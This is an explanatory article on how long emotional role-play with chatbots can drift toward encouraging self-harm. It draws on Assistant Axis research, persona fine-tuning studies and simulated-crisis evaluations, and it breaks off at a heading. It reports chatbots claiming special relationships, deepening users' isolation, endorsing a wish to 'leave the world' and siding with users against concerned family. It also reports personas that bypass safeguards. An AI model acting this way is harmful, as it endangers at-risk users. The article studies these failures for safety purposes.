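# How long emotional role-play with a chatbot can drift toward encouraging self-harm or suicide

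## Personas, long chats and what counts as encouraging self-harm

Emotional role-play with a chatbot is a conversation in which the chatbot speaks as a character, the user takes part in the fiction, and much of the talk concerns the user's own feelings. The character may be a lover, a friend, a figure from a novel or someone the user invented. Many people find this entertaining or comforting. But in some long conversations, a character that began by consoling a distressed user gradually comes to agree that the user's life is hopeless, speak well of death, or encourage suicide. Bereaved families have alleged this in court, and researchers have produced similar exchanges with simulated users (language models playing a person). Anyone in crisis, or worried about someone who is, can find support through Find a Helpline, an online directory of crisis services.

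### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers train the model to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting a story well requires some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants.

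A chatbot app uses this ability by laying out the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Developers now also adjust the model itself in a second phase, post-training, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful, harmless character that a chatbot plays by default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how firmly models hold to that character, describes the outcome as "a model adept at predicting what this Assistant character might say".

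It is unsettled how much of a chatbot's behaviour this picture explains. Marks and colleagues argue for it but are unsure how complete it is. They contrast two extreme readings, one in which the model merely runs the character, much as an operating system runs a program, and another in which it has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also treats the idea that pre-training teaches models to simulate characters as a hypothesis. An account of role-play needs only the claim that one model can speak as many characters and that the text it is given affects which one.

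A persona usually means the character a model speaks as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines it more strictly as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends has a single persona, because their values stay the same. The stricter definition is useful for checking role-play because it covers values as well as style. A chatbot can take on a tender or archaic voice and keep the Assistant's values, or its values can change too, and the first few lines of a chat may not show which has happened.

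### Three origins of a persona

The company behind an app often sets the chatbot's persona in the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions placed before the user's first message. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores how strongly each reply displays a persona, and defines the model's expression of that persona as the average score over the replies it would give to a particular instruction and situation. This average can be low under the default Assistant instruction and high when the instruction requests the persona. A safety test of the default chatbot is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in an app that has told it to be a jealous boyfriend.

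Users can also ask a chatbot to play a character. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The logs came from users or relatives who considered the conversations psychologically harmful. Most of the chats in which the model could be identified were with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. One user, who was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play it. Love letters followed, and the user developed romantic feelings for the chatbot.

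Sometimes a chatbot gradually moves away from the character it was meant to play without anyone asking it to, which researchers call persona drift. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a simulated conversation in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted into the role of romantic companion to a distressed user. Researchers can track this drift with the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model's internal activity is to the Assistant persona.

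In practice, the three origins overlap. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues first used the chatbot for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the characters it was playing. The origin still matters for prevention, because a company can read and test the persona in its own system prompt before release, whereas a persona that emerges at the two-hundredth message exists only in that transcript.

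### What the model receives at turn 1 and at turn 400

The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the app combines the instructions, the earlier messages and any memories it has stored into one text, called the context, and the model continues that text.

In a hypothetical chat, the company's instructions run to 500 words, each user message to 50 and each reply to 100. At turn 1, counting a user message and its reply as one turn, the model receives about 550 words, nearly all of them the company's. At turn 400, it receives the same instructions plus about 60,000 words of conversation. The instructions now make up less than 1% of the context, and the chatbot's own earlier replies make up about two thirds. Some real conversations are this long. The median conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs had only 14 messages, but ten of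 the 19 participants had at least one with more than 800 messages, or 400 turns, and the longest had 5,067 messages.

Every model has a maximum context length. When a chat exceeds it, the app has to drop some messages, typically the oldest, or replace them with a summary. Some apps also save short notes about the user and insert them into later chats. Products differ in how they do this. If a user mentions wanting to die at turn 30, the app may have cut that message by turn 400 while keeping the recent, affectionate exchanges in full. A summary might mention that the user is sad but omit the words that showed how serious it was. A well-designed memory system could keep the warning in the model's context.

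Starting a new chat does not always clear the persona either, because users can carry it over by hand. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several conversations, revising it along the way. Moore and colleagues report that others devised rituals and coded messages to preserve the memory of "their" chatbot between sessions.

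The model treats the chatbot's earlier replies as part of the script it is continuing. Marks and colleagues describe a small-scale version of this effect. When an attacker gets a reply to open with words of agreement, the most likely continuation is more agreement, because a character who starts a sentence that way is probably going to comply. They also cite experiments in which examples of a trait within the context strengthened that trait in the model's output. The same logic should apply across turns. A pet name at turn 20 makes another one in character at turn 21, and after 200 turns of agreeing with the user, disagreement would seem out of character. The chat can drift this way without any single reply departing far from the one before. Experiments would be needed to show how strong this pull is over hundreds of turns.

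Much of what accumulates in the context is agreement, owing to a tendency that researchers call sycophancy: a model agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. A common explanation is that people rate sample replies during post-training, developers train the model toward the replies that score well, and people like to hear that they are right. Moore and colleagues count six behaviours as sycophantic:

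- restating what the user said to signal understanding
- praising or encouraging the user
- explaining away contrary evidence
- telling users that others admire them
- attributing grand significance to their ideas
- claiming to understand them as nobody else does

The paper's category of sycophancy is broad enough to cover both a fair summary of the user's words, which any counsellor might offer, and a claim to be the only one who cares. This breadth probably explains part of the very high share of sycophantic chatbot messages, which the paper puts at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

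Role-play makes sycophancy harder to recognise because the user has asked the chatbot to go along with the story. Accepting every turn of the plot is good improvisation, but it becomes a problem when the plot expresses the user's actual despair.

### Companion chatbots, general assistants and how many people use them

A companion chatbot is made for an ongoing relationship with a character, while a general assistant such as ChatGPT is made for questions and tasks, though it will also play a character on request. Robb makes this distinction in *AI Companions Presentation*, for a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media. His definition includes chatting about one's day, talking through feelings, customising a digital companion and role-playing with fictional characters, and excludes homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The distinction fits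 products better than conversations, since all 19 participants in the study by Moore and colleagues expressed friendship or romantic interest toward their chatbot, and most of the identifiable chats were with a general assistant.

A minority of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults aged 18 to 29 use them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those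 aged 65 and over.

Surveys of teenagers give very different figures. Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) had described using companions as mainstream teenage behaviour. The California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, gives the Common Sense figures: 72% had ever used one, 52% did so at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. Most of the gap is probably because Pew asked what teenagers use chatbots for, while Common Sense's definition of a companion is broad enough to include anyone who has chatted with an AI about whatever was on their mind.

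Figures for adults vary in the same way. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship, four times Pew's share, and an estimate that 8% of British adults use it for "emotional purposes" every week. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional, which isn't comparable with the other figures because it is a share of conversations, not people. None of these numbers measures long emotional role-play. Pew's list of purposes for adults doesn't include it, though some of it may be counted under "fun or entertainment", which 25% of adults chose.

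### Six steps from a missed sign to practical help

"Encouraging self-harm" can mean several different things. A reply can fail a person with suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life that range from passing wishes to plans, in at least six ways:

1. Missing a sign of risk. The user hints at wanting to die, and the reply carries on with the story.
2. Validating hopelessness. The reply agrees that nothing will improve or that the user has no way out.
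3. Deepening isolation. The reply presents the character as the only one who understands, or steers the user away from other people.
4. Presenting death as good. The reply describes dying as desirable, whether inside the fiction or outside it.
5. Urging it. The reply encourages the user to act, or approves an intention the user has stated.
6. Giving practical help. The reply supplies information or planning that would make an attempt easier.

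The steps are ordered by how directly a reply pushes the user toward death. This is not a measured ranking of danger, since missing a warning sign when the user is at high risk may do more harm than a cruel reply the user dismisses. Conversations can also skip steps or fit two at once.

Step 2, validating hopelessness, is the easiest to confuse with good care. Moore and colleagues separately code replies that acknowledge the pain behind thoughts of self-harm, and they count these as appropriate because talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, though indulging fantasies about suicide may make matters worse. A reply validates hopelessness when it endorses the conclusion the user has drawn from the pain. If a study reports a rate of "validation" without specifying what the chatbot validated, it could be counting either kind of reply.

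Merging the steps also makes studies harder to compare. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots in the logs acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven of 69. The last figure comes from a single code covering methods, instructions and encouragement, so it mixes steps 5 and 6 and cannot be compared with results from a study that counts only practical help. Anthropic reports a still broader measure, the overall rate of harmful responses to 1,100 attempts to get round a model's safeguards across 44 categories of harm. That rate is useful for judging general robustness but tells us almost nothing about how a chatbot treats a suicidal user. A model could pass a test of step 6 by refusing every request for methods, yet repeatedly tell the same user that nobody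 else cares.

The count can miss step 1 entirely. Moore and colleagues looked only for explicit statements of a present or future wish or plan to self-harm. They had a language model flag candidates under a strict threshold, then two researchers read all 81 and kept 69. These checks are good reason to trust the 69, but the count would often leave out a wish to die that a user voiced through a character or a euphemism, along with the chatbot reply that failed to recognize it.

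## What an assigned persona changes in the model

Assigning a persona changes which reply fits the conversation. Suppose a user writes that nobody would notice if they disappeared. The Assistant persona would probably ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, or offer a crisis line. But if the system prompt has cast the chatbot as a ship's captain who has loved the user for years, the model is predicting the captain's next line, and captains in novels answer a remark like that with a vow or an embrace. The model can still give a hotline number, but the role makes this less likely because it would be an odd thing for the captain to say.

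Companion products depend on this consistency. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines role-play companions as systems constrained to maintain a persona, including the character's goals and beliefs, throughout the conversation. Developers can set up the persona quickly with a system prompt or train it into the model, which takes longer but produces a more faithful character. Deng and colleagues used prompts for their research platform, describing each character's attributes, backstory and some typical scenes. A writer could provide all three without considering what the character should do if the user is in danger.

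A chatbot can sometimes look after the user while staying in character. If it is playing a gentle captain, it could pause the voyage and ask the user directly about self-harm, and whoever wrote the persona could have included an instruction to do so. This is harder with a jealous lover who wants no rivals or a cynic who thinks hope is for fools, because concern would contradict their defining traits. A user who asked for the captain may also object if the chatbot drops the role, and that objection becomes part of the context for the next reply.

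### Words that mean one thing in the story and another outside it

Fiction also makes the user's own words harder to interpret. "I'm ready to leave" may be a cue for the captain to set sail, or it may mean that the user is ready to die. "I want to come home to you" could open a scene in the characters' cottage, mean that the user will log in again after school, or express a wish to die if the user believes the character is waiting somewhere outside this world. A friend playing the same game in person would hear the user's tone of voice, but the model has only the text, which is mostly story.

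The chatbot's answer is ambiguous too. A yes from the captain is affectionate within the plot, but it also gives approval to a user who meant self-harm or suicide. Asking out of character what the user meant would settle it, but the role makes the chatbot less likely to ask.

Ambiguity seems to be only part of the problem. In the simulated conversation from *The Assistant Axis* in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted into the role of a romantic companion, the user said that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, and later that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while holding the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) close to those of the Assistant persona. This time Llama suggested contact with other people and treated the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress, so the user's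 words were clear enough for this model to respond properly. However, nobody had assigned Llama the companion role, and one replayed chat cannot show how often this happens.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

To construct the Assistant Axis, the same researchers worked with three models whose internals are open to inspection: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they proceeded as follows:

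1. With the help of another language model, they drew up 275 roles, ranging from gamer to oracle, and five system prompts for each role. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work.
2. They put every question to the model under every prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. They collected another 1,200 replies to the same questions with neutral instructions or none, to capture the default Assistant.
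3. A language model judged how completely each reply took on the role. A fully role-played reply never mentions being an AI. The researchers discarded replies that showed no sign of the role, and kept a role only if at least ten usable replies remained.
4. They recorded the activations at a middle layer of the model and averaged them over all of a role's replies. This gave one long list of numbers per role, called a role vector.
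5. They averaged the vectors of the fully role-played characters and subtracted the result from the average for the default Assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

Subtracting any two averages yields some direction, so the researchers checked whether this one was meaningful. They separately calculated the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without using information about which replies came from the Assistant. In all three models, this direction had fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end, and the direction closely resembled the Assistant Axis. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest toward the fantastical end, which puts the typical companion character far from the Assistant.

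Part of the axis seems to form during pre-training, before the model is trained to be the Assistant. When the researchers pushed models that had only been pre-trained toward the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other professional helpers. Post-training appears to have built on these human examples, so a role that moves the model away from the Assistant may also move it away from its concept of a professional helper.

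Researchers place a reply on the axis by calculating its projection, a number for how far its activations extend in the Assistant's direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the default Assistant's activations average (5, 4) and the role-played characters' average (1, 1). The axis is the difference, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.8, 0.6). A reply with activations (3, 2) has a projection of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6.

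| Invented example | Activations | Projection on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Average default Assistant | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Average role-played character | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Reply as an angel | (3, 2) | 3.6 |
| Reply as a demon | (0, 6) | 3.6 |

The last two rows have different activations but the same projection because the axis measures only how far a character is from the Assistant.

### Does distance predict harmful answers?

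The researchers tested this in Qwen 3 32B with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of 275 role prompts and answered one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 possible openings. In the second turn, it was asked one of 440 harmful questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack. The researchers paired every opening with every harmful question, about 1.2 million combinations, and had a language model judge the answers.

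Openings further from the Assistant tended to lead to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in a linear fit, and the character's content accounts for some of the rest. "Angel" and "demon" were at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Openings at the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. Anthropic interprets this to mean that a model that leaves the Assistant persona also loses some of the safeguards that post-training attached to it.

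To test whether position on the axis affects behaviour, the study also altered the models' activations directly. Pushing activations away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unaltered model named the company that developed it, but the altered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In tests with personas chosen to defeat safeguards, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Pushing activations toward the Assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers.

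These effects are strong, but most of the questions were requests for harmful information or advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a persona would make a chatbot agree that life is hopeless.

### Personality without a plot

Even a brief personality description can weaken a model's refusals. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personalities into system prompts of about 50 words each and tested four models on roughly 380 prompts about subjects such as violence, medicine and privacy. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time with no persona and 17.3% on average with one. With a persona, the other three models averaged between 25.2% and 31.6%. The most dangerous personalities were largely the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. This similarity is good evidence that the description itself matters, since a quirk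 of one model would not produce the same ranking in another.

Describing a persona as kind does not guarantee safe answers. When Li and colleagues described a conscientious and agreeable personality to Llama in a prompt, 3.8% of its answers were unsafe. When they produced the same personality by altering the model's activations, 81.8% were unsafe. The reversal also appeared in a second model but was not universal. Companion apps that let users write their own characters rely on prompts, so the lower figure is closer to what their users would encounter. The higher figure suggests that developers who test a persona in one form and release it in another may miss unsafe behavior.

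Some personas make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), the role of a "Safety Monitor" raised the refusal rate on a set of attack prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. However, *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting a model with a positive persona gave only limited protection, and proposes training a safe role into the model instead. The effect of a persona may also change over time. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with a persona at first answered harmful requests more often than models without one, but became more like them as the dialogue continued.

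The result most relevant to self-harm comes from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which compared chatbots that only retrieved memories of the user with chatbots that also had a stored persona. Adding the persona raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 7%, and self-harm was one of the two categories with the sharpest increases. The paper suggests that a model may become more compliant to stay consistent with an empathetic persona. But the stored persona fields could describe either the user or the character, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of playing a role.

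### Training a model to stay in character

A developer can make a character more convincing by fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of that character speaking). The most informative study of how this affects safety is *Beware of Your Po!* by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 roles and gave the resulting models a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

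Refusal rates differed widely between characters. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94%. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety in general, so some of the overall drop may have nothing to do with role-play, but this doesn't easily explain the gap of 70 percentage points between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine.

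In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B on role-play data, varying the villains' share of the dialogue from zero to half. As that share grew, the model became better at reproducing characters' knowledge and style, but its scores on offensiveness and bias got steadily worse. These safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, which are a fairly indirect measure of how a model treats someone in conversation.

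Training a model to play roles better does not have to make it this much less safe. Zhao and colleagues developed a training method that estimates whether each example teaches the role or mainly teaches unsafe behaviour. When an example mainly teaches unsafe behaviour, the method keeps the model close to its original responses. Across ten roles, LLaMA refused 92.5% of harmful requests after this training, compared with 76.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and it played its characters about equally well with either method. The models in this experiment had at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the largest models in use, and the researchers leave open whether the method works on larger ones.

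Neither study is about the characters that lonely users tend to choose, such as a devoted partner. Unlike Freddy Krueger, a devoted partner may be trained on data that contains nothing a filter would flag as unsafe. If this character causes harm, it is more likely to do so by loyally agreeing with the user when a less attached listener would not.

### Companion characters in simulated crises

Two studies from October 2026 tested companion characters directly. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play companions to simulated users, who pushed the conversation toward one of 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and control. The tested model saw only its character's description and the dialogue. The share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. The two-turn test also used Qwen3-32B, so the link between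 distance and harm may well be weaker in models with better safety training. Every model was playing a character, so the results don't show how much of each rate was due to the role.

In the other study, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns between public chatbots and simulated users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. They tested the default model of Character.AI, a large companion platform, as three characters: a best friend, a bully and a therapist. A language model checked each reply and flagged harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or taking the place of professional care. It raised at least five flags in 85% of conversations with the friend, 86.7% with the bully and 92.5% with the therapist.

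The therapist persona did worst, and the choice between a friend and a bully made little difference. Comparison with general assistants suggests that the product as a whole has a larger effect than the choice of persona. In their ordinary mode, Claude Sonnet 5 reached five flags in 10% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 16.7%. But Grok 4.3, also a general assistant with no companion role, did so in 82.5%. The products differ in their underlying models, training and system prompts as well as their personas, and Liao and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these causes. Separating them would require running the same model with and without the character, against the same simulated users.

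The measured rate of harm for Replika, another companion app, depends heavily on the method of counting. In the study of suicidal crises, 76.7% of its conversations contained five or more flags. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judged 6.2% of Replika's responses harmful when a simulated user expressed passive suicidal thoughts, and none when the thoughts were active. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second a share of responses, and a low rate per response can add up over 20 turns. The first study also uses a broad list of harmful behaviours. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat either number as Replika's true rate. In the second study, nearly all the harm came from responses that mirrored the user, as a loyal character usually would.

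## How emotional conversation moves a model out of its assistant role

A chatbot can leave the Assistant persona even when nobody has asked it to play another character. *The Assistant Axis* tracked the positions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama on the axis, reply by reply, as they talked with simulated users. The models mostly stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about code or prose, but moved away when the user discussed emotional difficulties or pressed them about their own nature.

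### Four kinds of conversation

The conversations fell into four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five characters for the simulated user to play, and a language model generated 20 topics per character, making 100 conversations per domain. One therapy-like character was a perfectionist graduate student who turned to chatbots late at night, when no therapist was available. One of the student's topics was why minor feedback from an advisor felt paralysing. The model under test had no system prompt, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

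Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in a separate run of the experiment, so the results would depend less on the habits of one model. With three models under test, this comes to about 3,600 conversations. For every turn, the researchers averaged the activations across the conversations in a domain and projected that average onto the Assistant Axis.

All three models drifted in both therapy-like and philosophical conversations, no matter which model played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing tasks, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice. Llama drifted further in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones, so emotional conversation isn't the strongest trigger for every model.

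A user's stress alone doesn't seem to be enough to move a model out of its assistant role. One coding topic had a student who was anxious because a partner was counting on them, and one writing topic had an editor whose mind was racing before a deadline. These users wanted working code or a tighter paragraph, whereas the therapy-like conversations were about the user's feelings. But the simulated users had instructions to share feelings only when this would get them better help, so the model may have seen little of the coder's anxiety.

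Other parts of those instructions make the users less realistic. The users were told to write no more than about two sentences at a time, avoid politeness and evoke "interesting persona behavior" from the other model. The last instruction could have encouraged drift, but it applied in all four domains, so it can't explain why therapy-like talk differed from coding. A distressed person may well write longer, messier messages, and nobody knows whether that would increase or reduce the drift.

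When one model plays the user for another, the two can also influence each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and compared the results with debates between two copies of the same model. The partners influenced each other's style and behaviour, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Some of the drift in a simulated conversation could come from this mutual influence, which might not occur with a human user.

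The four-domain experiment also differs from a companion app in its starting point. Its models began as the Assistant and had room to move away, whereas an app's character may be far from the Assistant before the user types anything. Emotional conversation might push such a character further away, make little difference, or work against the fading of assigned personas that *Persistent Personas?* observed over long dialogues. The experiment can't show which of these would happen.

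### The messages that come before drift

To find out what moved the models, the researchers grouped users' messages by meaning and looked at which groups preceded the highest and lowest projections.

| Replies stayed near the Assistant after | Replies moved away from the Assistant after |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on the model's own processes |
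| Technical questions | Demands that it describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests for a specific authorial voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional vulnerability |

The disclosures don't have to be dramatic. In Anthropic's example, the user describes a pottery class where their hands shook so badly that they couldn't centre the clay. This contains no sign of a crisis for a detector to flag.

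Emotional role-play can include all four types of message in the right-hand column. A user may confide in a character, ask for replies in its voice, ask what it feels, and object when the chatbot answers that it is only a program. Combining these messages seems likely to move a model at least as far away from its assistant role as disclosure alone, although the researchers didn't test combinations.

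The reason disclosure has this effect is less clear. A late-night confession may call for a reply from a close friend rather than from the kind of consultant who would answer a question about databases. A therapist could also answer the confession, but a model replying as a therapist should stay fairly close to the Assistant, as it should in other professional helping roles. Drift in therapy-like talk may therefore mean the model has begun to sound more like a confidant than a professional.

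Another possibility is that the axis partly reflects emotional language, so that any reply about grief would have a lower projection than one about spreadsheets. Warmth alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the traits closest to Llama's default Assistant included "patient", "generous" and "supportive", and in Qwen the contrast between empathetic and blunt characters seemed to lie along a separate direction. The experiment measured only the models' positions on the axis, not how many of the therapy-like conversations contained a harmful reply.

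### Wear, or a response to the latest message?

On average, the models' positions fell as the therapy-like conversations went on. It looks as if each emotional exchange loosened the Assistant persona a little more. The researchers used a regression to measure how well the latest user message alone predicted a model's position.

The researchers converted about 15,000 messages for each model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning, so that messages about similar things have similar numbers. They then fitted two formulas, one to predict the position of the model's next reply on the Assistant Axis and one to predict how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Each formula multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, using the weights that gave the best predictions. They measured success with R², the share of the variation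 that a formula accounts for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

For position, R² was between 0.53 and 0.77. For the change since the previous reply, it was only 0.10.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that a request for a recipe always gets a reply at position 6, a complaint about loneliness gets one at 4, and an expression of despair gets one at 2. If the latest message is about loneliness, the reply will be at 4, but whether that is a rise or a fall depends on the previous message. It is a fall of 2 if the previous message asked for a recipe and a rise of 2 if it expressed despair.

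The results are closer to the recipe example than to wear. If each emotional message wore the model down by half a point, the latest message would predict the change in its position well, but the position itself would depend on how many such messages had come before. The average position falls during therapy-like talk at least partly because the messages change. A user mentions feeling lonely, receives a tender answer and confides something more painful, which invites a more intimate reply. On this account, the model is responding to the latest message, but its earlier replies helped prompt it.

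Two other observations support this reading. When the researchers repeated the measurements using the direction along which the role vectors differed most, some writing conversations started far from the Assistant and then moved back toward it. In one case study, the user first instructed Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen gave unethical answers, and its projection dropped. After a run of practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range. Wear would not reverse just because the user asked something ordinary. Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

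However, the regression is weaker evidence than its R² might suggest. Its messages came from all four domains, so it may predict well partly because it can distinguish messages about code from messages about grief. Neighbouring messages also tend to be similar, which makes the changes between replies small, noisy and hard to predict under almost any theory. The regression also did not compare the same message after different histories, which would directly test whether earlier turns matter.

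In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using programming sessions instead of emotional ones. They asked 23 models the same unrelated questions after excerpts from a real 1,242-turn coding session and after meaningless filler of the same length. A language model rated how assistant-like each answer was from 0 to 3. For 17 of the 23 models, answers scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding excerpts than after the filler. For example, after the coding excerpts, a model that would normally say it had no preferences might name Python as its favourite language.

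Earlier conversation can therefore change a model's answer to an identical question, and a persona that stays the same through fifteen turns of coding may still change in a much longer session. But the shift was often present at the first snapshot and did not build up steadily, which is further evidence against the persona gradually weakening as a conversation goes on. Having a favourite programming language is also a very mild departure from the Assistant, and Ding and colleagues describe a change in the style of the answers, not in a hidden identity.

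### How Llama went from caution to approval

Llama 3.3 70B became a romantic companion without being asked, and that conversation shows how such a response can develop over many turns. The table places the conversation's stages on the six-step scale of ways a reply can fail someone at risk.

| The simulated user expressed | Llama's response | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attachment to the model | Cautiously described its goal as providing assistance and information | None |
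| Continuing attachment | Claimed a special relationship with the user | 3, deepening isolation |
| No wish to talk to anyone else | Went along with the withdrawal | 3, deepening isolation |
| A wish to leave the world behind | Endorsed it and presented it as relief | 4, presenting death as good, and 5, urging it |

The turning point came when Llama claimed a special relationship with the user, telling them, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." It had no basis for this, since a model retains nothing from its conversations with other people. The sentence would be harmless flattery in many contexts, but this user was already becoming attached, and it gave them a reason to think the chatbot offered something other people could not.

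By the time the user rejected all other company, it was in character for Llama to welcome this devotion rather than suggest calling a friend. The user then went from talking about leaving other people to talking about leaving the world, in much the same language, so a reply that treated the second as a continuation of the first would fit the story.

Whether the last reply reaches step 5 depends on what the user meant. "Leave the world behind" could refer to a hermit's life, in which case Llama was still encouraging isolation. The researchers regard it as an expression of suicidal thoughts, and after everything the user had said, this was at least possible and needed checking. Llama also failed to recognise an emergency, which is step 1, so the first step on the scale occurred at the end of the conversation, together with the most serious ones. A safeguard designed on the assumption that a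 chatbot passes through the steps in order would have assessed this conversation incorrectly.

Llama's projection on the Assistant Axis fell slowly throughout the conversation as the user's messages became more intense. The decline could be explained equally well by those messages or by the cumulative effect of a long conversation. The replay with activations held near the Assistant is better evidence that the drift contributed to the harm, because the user's messages stayed the same.

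### How Qwen deepened isolation without mentioning death

In a second conversation, the problem was less obvious. The simulated user told Qwen 3 32B that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience, and Qwen offered to be someone who would always listen without judgment, which is close to what a counsellor might say. The user then proposed drastic changes to their life, including going off-grid, and Qwen promised to go with them. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen promised to stay forever and never ask them to change that.

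In the second half of the conversation, this is step 3. Qwen also missed a possible allusion to suicide, which is step 1. The published account doesn't show Qwen praising death or approving a plan, and most of its promises would look supportive on their own. The harm lies in what Qwen left out. The user was frightened and had a trauma to disclose, and needed Qwen to suggest at least once that they could tell another person.

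Qwen also took a user's side against the people around them in a philosophical conversation. The user believed they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user repeatedly pushed back, it assured them that they were not losing touch with reality and that a concerned relative could not see what they saw. This matters for role-play because conversations with a beloved character can easily turn to whether the character is real.

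The researchers chose these conversations to illustrate the problem. In each case study, a person or a language model imitated behaviour that might lead to worrying replies. The conversations show that ordinary-looking talk can lead to such replies without any trick to defeat the safeguards, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Attachment in newer models

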